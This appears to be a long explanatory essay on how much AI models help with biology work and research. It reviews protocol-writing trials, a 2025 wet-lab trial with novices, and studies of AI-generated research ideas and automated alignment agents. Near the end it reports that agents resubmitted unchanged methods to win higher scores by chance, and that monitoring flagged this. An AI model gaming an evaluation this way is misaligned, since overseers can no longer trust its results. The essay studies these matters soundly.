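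Written tests can also understate how useful a model is. They usually allow only one final answer, whereas someone in a laboratory can try a suggestion, see it fail and ask again. A model that gives the right diagnosis on its third attempt gets no credit on the VCT but could still rescue an experiment, provided the failures are visible and the materials don't run out. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model is useless in practice. Nor does a high score establish that a novice could act on the model's advice, and the 2025 laboratory trial found much less uplift than the written studies.

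### Trials with trained biologists

AI companies have run written trials with people who already know biology, since these are the people who might carry out a better plan. Anthropic describes two such trials in the system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests). The participants had doctoral-level training in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence.

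One trial gave participants 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders marked the protocols against a rubric with 18 critical points, where any error would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six participants who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

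The groups were small and their conditions varied. In an earlier round, people who used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those who later used its successor, but they had four days to do the work instead of three. The evidence that AI users did better than the internet-only group is stronger than the evidence for ranking the models.

Because a single critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, reducing the average number of failures may barely raise the chance of success. If errors at the 18 points were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 failures would leave about a 0.03% chance of a protocol with none, and an average of 4.3 would raise it to about 0.7%. Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable. On the same assumptions, about 15% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 1.8. Correcting the last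 few errors raises the chance of success far more than correcting the first few, so uplift could grow quickly from here. Anthropic stresses that someone with a perfect protocol would still be far from carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the protocol five times on its own, with extra tools. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as trained biologists averaged when working with the model. Here too, the biologists made no clear difference, but five runs are too few to show that they added nothing.

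In the other trial, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic scenario using the model. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed, and they saw no clear improvement over earlier models. In several cases, a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without objecting. But specialists in virology and defence who tested the same model consistently reached scenarios that were largely feasible on paper. Their median rating of its help was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time. Their existing knowledge seems to have made the difference, mostly by helping them recognize which suggestions to discard.

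Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training towards known weapons, but judges that it can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones, because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor and it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. On this account, ideas and judgement still limit the most ambitious projects, even before laboratory work begins. Written trials don't test execution, so they can't show whether it is a bottleneck too.

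Anthropic's September card also describes a defensive exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from technical details, such as catching a conflict between parts of the plan that the model had not flagged.

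Anthropic doesn't report any team working without the model, so the exercise can't show how much of this levelling the model caused. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but that is their opinion, and the novices' accounts of what had helped them didn't reliably match what had improved their answers.

A more recent exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 had a similar outcome, according to Anthropic's November results, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for the submissions made with Opus 5.5. By these estimates, AI is saving experts more time, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new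 its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross Anthropic's higher threshold, but doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a model that did. He also wants the company to say what result would have changed its decision. Anthropic had set at least one such criterion for Mythos Preview. If a third of the experts, and at least three, had given that model the top rating, Anthropic would have taken this as a meaningful sign that it might cross the higher threshold. None of the experts did.

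## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory, about half of them with access to AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that the models did not significantly raise the number of people who completed the main tasks. In November 2026 a second look at the participants' notebooks found that many of them had failed while planning the work on a computer, before the hands-on stage. Some readers had earlier concluded that hands-on skill was the bottleneck.

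### How the trial worked

The participants came from the Boston area, and most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but about half studied biology or a related science. Those who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. The participants were therefore probably better prepared to learn than a random group of adults.

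An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which novices also used in the Scale AI and SecureBio study of written tasks. GPT-5 became available to them in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a weak result. The researchers blocked all known AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

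All participants received four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them laboratory safety but gave no technical guidance. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to work out a procedure, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could repeat a task as often as time allowed. They could read online forums but were not allowed to post questions, email anyone for help, or study the techniques at home.

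The trial had five tasks. The first, a warm-up, was to measure very small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, the core tasks, were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

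Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with codes, and the researchers mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them. Most of the criteria were measurements, such as the share of cells still alive, so the assessments depended little on opinion.

### Results

| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
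| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks (P = 0.759). This measure shows no sign that models helped, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more model users had finished, their group would have been ahead. The researchers had expected much higher completion rates when they planned the trial.

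The best evidence of uplift comes from cell culture. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059), but model users also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of model users succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others (P = 0.025). I would call this evidence only suggestive, because the tests of success rates were one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit from models, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

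Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It allows for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill, and it uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. The estimated success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI as without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may not have helped at all. On the written tasks, some of the same AI models had raised novices' odds of a correct answer 4.16-fold, which more than tripled their accuracy. A gain in success rates that large looks unlikely here, because the interval's upper end is below 3.

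The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few extra people who get far can put their group ahead at every step. On the partial-success measures that the researchers had registered in advance, model users were ahead in three of the four tasks. The pattern still fits an assistant that helps people start and make progress but doesn't get many more of them to finish within eight weeks.

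The internet group's results show what people can learn without a teacher or an AI model. More than half learned to culture human cells, a skill that laboratories usually teach in person. Half the group had succeeded after about 45 days, compared with 31 days for the model group. Both figures fit SecureBio's estimate that learning to run a whole protocol takes weeks to months. The much lower success rates on the other core tasks fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that each stage of a project requires different skills.

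Participants who completed one hard task were more likely to complete the other. In the internet group, 18% completed DNA assembly and 12% completed virus production. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about 2% would have completed both, but at least 6.6% did. In the model group, the expected figure was about 3% and the actual figure was at least 5.2%. So a small minority of novices did far better than the rest, with or without AI. This matters for judging the risk because someone who persists with such a project for months may resemble that minority more than the average participant.

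### What forecasters had expected

Most people who forecast these results expected both groups to do better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The table gives the median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

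| Forecasters | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they overestimated the novices. Their two median forecasts differ by only ten percentage points, compared with 15 for the whole sample. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between types of forecaster could be due to chance.

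The results changed the forecasters' view of the overall danger only slightly. Before the trial ended, their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that in 2028 people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards it was 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

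Parry and colleagues also asked the respondents to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled their estimate. This would make sense if they saw laboratory skill as only one of several things an attacker needs, along with intent, materials and the ability to carry out the later steps.

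### How participants used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) in total.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video comes closer than text to conveying somatic knowledge because it can show how an experienced person holds a tool or what healthy cells look like, which are hard to describe in words.

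About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, though the true share may be lower because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Photographs are one of the few ways a model can check how an experiment is going, so these people may have missed some of the most useful help. However, participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and heavier use of the models made no clear difference. Neither result is strong evidence, since people who are struggling may well ask more questions.

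Between the second week and the eighth, model users also came to think that the models helped them less, while the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model users' change of opinion probably had something to do with the models and not just with the difficulty of the work.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models that beat experts on written tests helped so little in this trial. Experts write the test questions, whereas a novice may ask the wrong question and miss a mistake in the answer. Participants may also have lacked the skill to get the most out of the models. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, develops the second point in a 2026 essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR. He writes that a trial like this measures the model and its user together, and that people may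 need months to learn how to use a new model or to build tools that make it more useful.

### Planning failures that looked like bench failures

Both explanations concern how people used the models' advice. A third possibility is that much of the advice was wrong. To test this, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on DNA assembly, the one task in which the model group had done worse.

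Participants first had to choose pieces of DNA that would fit together from a supplied collection, along with a suitable method for joining them. This step needed no manual skill and could be done on a computer, so a language model might be expected to help. By the trial's original count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. On these figures, 21% of the people with a workable plan succeeded at the bench, and manual skill appeared to be the bottleneck.

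Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a flaw in that count. It had credited everyone who requested the right pieces, even if they also requested several wrong ones. Requesting extra pieces is sensible for someone who is unsure, but that person still has to choose which ones to use. The notebooks recorded which pieces people actually tried to join. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method, which left 29 people whose last attempt could have worked.

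| People in the model group | Original count | Notebook count |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | up to 41% |
| Would have finished if all 60 had a workable plan | about 13 | up to about 25 |

The last row applies each success rate at the bench to all 60 people. Perfect advice about the plan would have added about one finisher on the original figures, but could have doubled the number on the corrected ones. Better bench work would also have helped, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. So the task had at least two serious obstacles, planning and bench work, and the original count had included planning failures among the bench failures.

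The 41% is an upper estimate because the 29 were probably not typical. Someone careful enough to find the right plan, or to notice that a model's suggestion was wrong, may also be more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that we can't know whether the other 31 would have made another mistake in the laboratory if they had started with the right plan. If all of them had, the success rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. The success rate if everyone had started with the right plan is therefore probably between 20% and 41%.

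Using the last attempt may also push the figure up. A person who tried the right plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one would count as a planning failure, although the first problem was manual. But the figure could also be too low, because anyone who spent weeks on a wrong plan had little time left to practise the right one. The two upward effects seem more likely to dominate, but confirming this would require reading the notebooks attempt by attempt.

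The conversations suggest that the wrong plans came in large part from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that the 2025 models performed badly when prompts were poorly written. The trial's report also describes models inventing wrong DNA sequences and recommending unsuitable materials. Model users submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but took about as long to arrive at the correct materials, because they had to discover that the model's quick answer was wrong.

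According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 models they examined no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back at this step. These models recommend the right pieces and method where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones, and they handle vague or badly worded questions better. The last improvement may matter most for novices, who often don't know which details to give a model.

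SecureBio had argued a month earlier that people overrate the skill barrier, so this reanalysis supports its existing position. The evidence is still good, because it rests on what participants wrote at the time. But much of the barrier remains. Better advice on this step would not directly help with the physical part of the task, or with virus production, which only 18% of the model group managed. Novices also have to follow accurate advice to benefit from it, and in the written study they often scored worse than the models they were consulting.

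### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a result in the same direction as the cell culture result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten of the laboratory's employees who had never done practical biology. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used the internet alone. The laboratory notes that OpenAI provided the models. Over three days, each person tried to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein, a routine exercise in genetic engineering.

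Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it (the internet group). If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Most of the gap arose on the second day, which four people in the internet group reached and one passed, while three of the five model users passed.

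Those who failed could try again, and one more person in each group then succeeded. This brought the model group to four out of five. The paper reports three out of five for the internet group, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, including by suggesting how to question the model. The final totals therefore can't show what either group would have achieved without expert help, and Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as definitive.

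The researchers' observations of how people worked are more useful. In early tests, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video. They found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. This is a simple example of the mismatch between instructions and laboratory that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, warns that such confident errors can waste hours and lead people to improvise unsafely. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers switched to o1, but participants then complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

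### How far the trial reflects a real project

Active Site's participants had several advantages that a person working alone would lack. Their laboratory was fully equipped, so they did not have to buy materials or set up equipment. The researchers simplified the DNA assembly task. They also kept the tasks separate and supplied ready-made DNA for virus production, so a flawed result in one task could not ruin the next. Completing all three core tasks was therefore much easier than completing the project they represent.

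Other features made the work harder than it might be in real life. Participants had at most 156 hours of laboratory time and could not read about the techniques in the evenings or ask anyone for advice. A determined person could spend a year on the work and write to strangers for advice under a pretext. They might also feel more urgency than students paid by the hour with a completion bonus. These restrictions applied to both groups, so their effect on overall success rates is clearer than their effect on the difference between groups. More time could make AI seem more useful, if model users turned their lead on the early steps into finished tasks, or less useful, if the internet group caught up.

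*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary that compares this trial with the written study, suggests that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the physical barriers, although the staff or the laboratory's checks might stop the project. The commentary concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That may be right, but the two are harder to separate in light of the notebooks, which show that part of what looked like a physical obstacle in the trial was a mistake in planning.

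The models used in the trial are now old. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and METR has published Righetti's proposal to run in-depth trials about every six months. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, but before the notebook analysis came out, forecasters predicted that 7% of a model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, and newer models have stopped giving it, 7% looks too low to me, although a trial this size could easily miss the difference between 7% and, say, 12%.

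Newer models still make many mistakes when they help with practical work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published protocol to a new experiment, and asked nine models to do the same on paper. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. SecureBio thinks adapting a protocol is one of the skills that take people months or years to learn, so a partly reliable model could save a novice a lot of time, but it could also mislead them, as the 2025 models did.

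### Do experts matter more than novices?

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. They argue that better models should help experts before beginners, because experts know what to ask, can spot a bad answer and already have the manual skills. Waiting for novices to succeed would therefore mean noticing the danger late. Aum Shinrikyo gives this argument some historical support, since the head of its biological programme had trained in virology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed and notes that the effect may depend on what users already know. It suggests that experts could use AI to bridge gaps between their own field and a neighbouring one. Aum's virologist had such a gap because he had to work with bacteria.

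The main reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose there are a thousand untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same tiny fraction of each group wants to cause mass harm. Trained people then account for most of the expected successful attacks only if each is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. A gap that large seems implausible for a simple project, since several per cent of the novices in this trial completed the core tasks. It is quite plausible for a very difficult one, because a novice's chance may be close to zero. The answer therefore depends on how much skill the easiest dangerous project requires, which is also what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio disagree about.

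The trial doesn't show whether experts would gain more from AI. Participants with a little more biology experience did not benefit measurably more or less from the models in cell culture, but even the most experienced of them was close to a beginner. Experts may have less room to improve on routine tasks, because they already succeed at most of them. Any large uplift would be more likely to appear in unfamiliar or original work, which Righetti expects to be much harder to study. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and nobody can specify in advance exactly what would count as success in an experiment that has never been done. The research could also be dangerous, unlike growing standard cells or making a harmless virus.

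## Research ideas judged before and after they are carried out

Original research is easier to study in AI than in biology because testing an AI idea often takes only code and computer time. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), reviewers rated a language model's proposals as more novel than those of working researchers. The same team then had other researchers carry out the ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared.

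### AI and expert ideas on paper

The study covered only new ways of prompting language models, a topic within natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to write one proposal each within ten days. An AI system running on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a proposal on each person's topic. For each topic, it looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small check experts could not tell the human proposals from the AI ones. Then 79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them.

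The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three tests. Reviewers also rated the AI ideas somewhat more exciting and slightly less feasible. The difference in feasibility could be due to chance, and so could the AI ideas' small lead in overall score (4.85 against 4.68).

The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on, which is close to typical for them.

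The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers for a major AI conference, who see papers with results, reached 71.9% on the same measure. An idea's overall score correlated strongly with its novelty score (0.73) but barely with its feasibility score (0.10).

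The system was also poor at choosing among its own ideas. For a third group of proposals, the study's first author picked the best AI ideas by hand instead of using the system's ranking. These proposals had an average overall score of 5.34, about half a point higher than the system's own choices, and only 17 of the 49 proposals appeared in both groups. The study compared each AI group only with the human one, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but it suggests that the system had generated better ideas than the ones it ranked highest.

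### Experts carry out the ideas

For the 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to turn these proposals into finished projects. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them, without learning whether it came from a person or an AI. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average (113 on the human ideas and 94 on the AI ideas). A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

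| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' after execution on all four measures, and each of these differences was statistically significant. The human ideas finished ahead on all four, but the evidence for that lead is weaker. None of the differences after execution was significant when each project counted as one data point. When each of the 181 reviews counted as one, the human lead was significant on everything except novelty, but the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI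 ideas lost their lead, but not whether they ended up worse.

The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, found a weakness in the AI's ideas that reviewers could not see on paper. Its title could be misread to mean that AI was bad at execution, but people did all the execution, for both kinds of idea.

### Why the scores fell

Changes or poor work by the people carrying out the ideas seem unlikely to explain the result. The researchers forbade substantial changes to a proposed method and checked every change that participants asked to make. Participants made an average of 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas, all to details such as the choice of data set. Reviewers rated the two groups' projects as almost equally faithful to the original proposals (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and gave their code the same average score.

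In six projects, all based on AI ideas, participants saved time and money by replacing the planned human judges, often native speakers or other experts, with automatic scoring. One reviewer had praised an idea for its plan to use native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished project then complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. But when Si and colleagues excluded all six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

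A better explanation is that the reviewers had been guessing how the experiments would turn out. One wrote of an AI proposal, "This is pretty hard to predict", and said it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, almost every reviewer considered them. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned when judging the proposals. When tested, one AI idea for making a model more empathetic worked little better than prompting the model to show empathy.

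Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out happened to start with a score of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the original study. The human ideas did not start with unusually high scores. Even if chance accounts for that whole half point, it explains only about a quarter of the 1.88-point fall.

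For both AI and human ideas, scores before execution mostly predicted later scores poorly. The AI ideas that most excited reviewers before execution even tended to excite the second group of reviewers less. Expert opinion of an untried idea is therefore weak evidence of the idea's quality.

These results concern a model that is now two and a half years old, and only one kind of project. The researchers chose ideas about prompting because they take few resources to try.

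### Do newer models have a wider range of ideas?

Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas that the 2024 system generated on a topic were distinct. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, July 2026) found that newer models also return to the same kinds of idea. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, the researchers identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave those works' titles and abstracts to nine language models, and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and AI ideas, including its own, into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

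About 12% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas, compared with 23% to 39% of each model's.

To compare whole distributions, the researchers added up the absolute differences between the human and AI shares in every category and halved the total. The result is the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human pattern. For motivations, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 35%. Every model's share of connecting ideas exceeded the human share by about 35 percentage points or more, so this excess accounts for essentially all of Gemini's gap.

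Ideas that fall within a narrow range can still be good individually. The model that sorted the ideas also rated how precisely each one identified the problem to be solved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored about as well as those in the human papers. The instructions to look for gaps across the supplied papers may also have caused some of the narrowing, because they encourage ideas that connect those papers. The human researchers had no such instructions.

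The comparison is also between untested AI ideas and human ideas that had already held up in experiments and passed peer review. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traced how eight projects in machine learning and language processing developed and found that a specific result or paper prompted the decisive change in each. One team wanted a system that could turn tables into sentences after seeing only a few hundred examples. Its first experiments showed that copying words from the table was easy to learn from so few examples but writing fluently was not, so the team used an existing language model for the writing. The idea came from running those experiments, and a model that has read only the earlier papers doesn't have such results to work from.

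Li and Chen also showed a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, which suggests that the text of an idea doesn't reliably show whether anyone has tested it. Letting the judge look up related literature did not stop it from preferring rewrites.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark from November, compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six models using only literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and general methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the real papers on expected success, and gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This is some evidence that the models were not finding good opportunities that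 researchers had missed. But the 2026 papers had the advantage of being finished work, and expected success is the kind of judgement that proved unreliable in the execution study.

### AI that tests its own ideas

If a model's ideas look better than they are, one remedy is to test them and give the model the results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models propose ideas in ordinary words and turn each one into changes to an existing program. A computer cluster then runs the experiment and returns a score.

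The system worked on two tasks. One was to train a small language model from scratch to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The other was to make a model about twelve times that size better at mathematics through further training within a time limit. In each round of an evolutionary search, the system generated variations on the ideas that had beaten the original program, as well as new ideas unlike those it had tried. After ten rounds, it had beaten the original program on both tasks.

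| Task | Original program | AI search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to reach the training standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

In mathematics, the AI search roughly matched the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. Its best training time was far from the human record on a public leaderboard in December 2025, which was more than nine times faster.

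In a test with GPT-5, searching with feedback from earlier results did clearly better than generating the same number of ideas without seeing any results. However, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions. Sonnet's winning entry in mathematics came in the second round, when it removed some standard parts of the training method and carefully tuned the settings.

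In automatic testing, bad execution can also look like a bad idea. If the code for an idea fails to run, the system learns nothing about whether the idea was good. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own mathematics ideas, 84% of them ran successfully, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas.

Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. This method changes the model itself so that it produces more of whatever earned a high score. In mathematics, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. The 34% average was still below the unmodified program's 48%, partly because ideas that failed to run counted as zero. On the other task, two simple changes made up 51 of the model's 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

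This happened because training rewarded the average score. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50%, while an ambitious one scores 70% one time in ten and otherwise crashes and scores zero. Ambitious ideas then average only 7%, so training steers the model away from them. But a researcher who tries 20 independent ambitious ideas has an 88% chance of at least one success, and usually needs only one. In the experiment, ideas that followed longer reasoning crashed more often, and the model learned to reason less.

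Both tasks used small models and short training runs, and Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas would still help at larger scales. The results therefore show that AI can search for improvements to a score, which is easier than finding improvements that hold at larger scales.

### Automated alignment researchers

A project at Anthropic applied a similar loop to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

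Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey, proposed training methods, tried each one in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared their results. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the remaining gap it closed, so going from 60% to 80% counted as 0.5. The final score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

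The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The data brought that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

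Chen and colleagues don't treat this as an equal contest, and it was far from one. The researchers submitted their ideas without testing or revising them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 tested methods. Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates quality. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random error with a standard deviation of one point, the top score would still be about 2.6 points above the average. The scoring rule was also hard on untested ideas, because an idea had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The researchers might have fixed some of these problems after seeing one result.

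A second comparison gives better evidence about the value of the starting idea. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so human direction added no measurable benefit, although the agents in both sets had read the same survey of human research.

The agents didn't need a wide variety of ideas either. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from earlier published work, and the range of ideas had no clear relation to how well they did. The researchers also forced two runs to produce more novel methods. In an independent audit, one of the winning methods did much better than the usual kind and the other did worse.

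Repeated testing also gives agents a way to cheat. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

### When judgement matters more than ideas

The agents could manage with poor judgement because each idea took so little effort to test. At the earlier study's 103 hours per project, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work to carry out 150 ideas.

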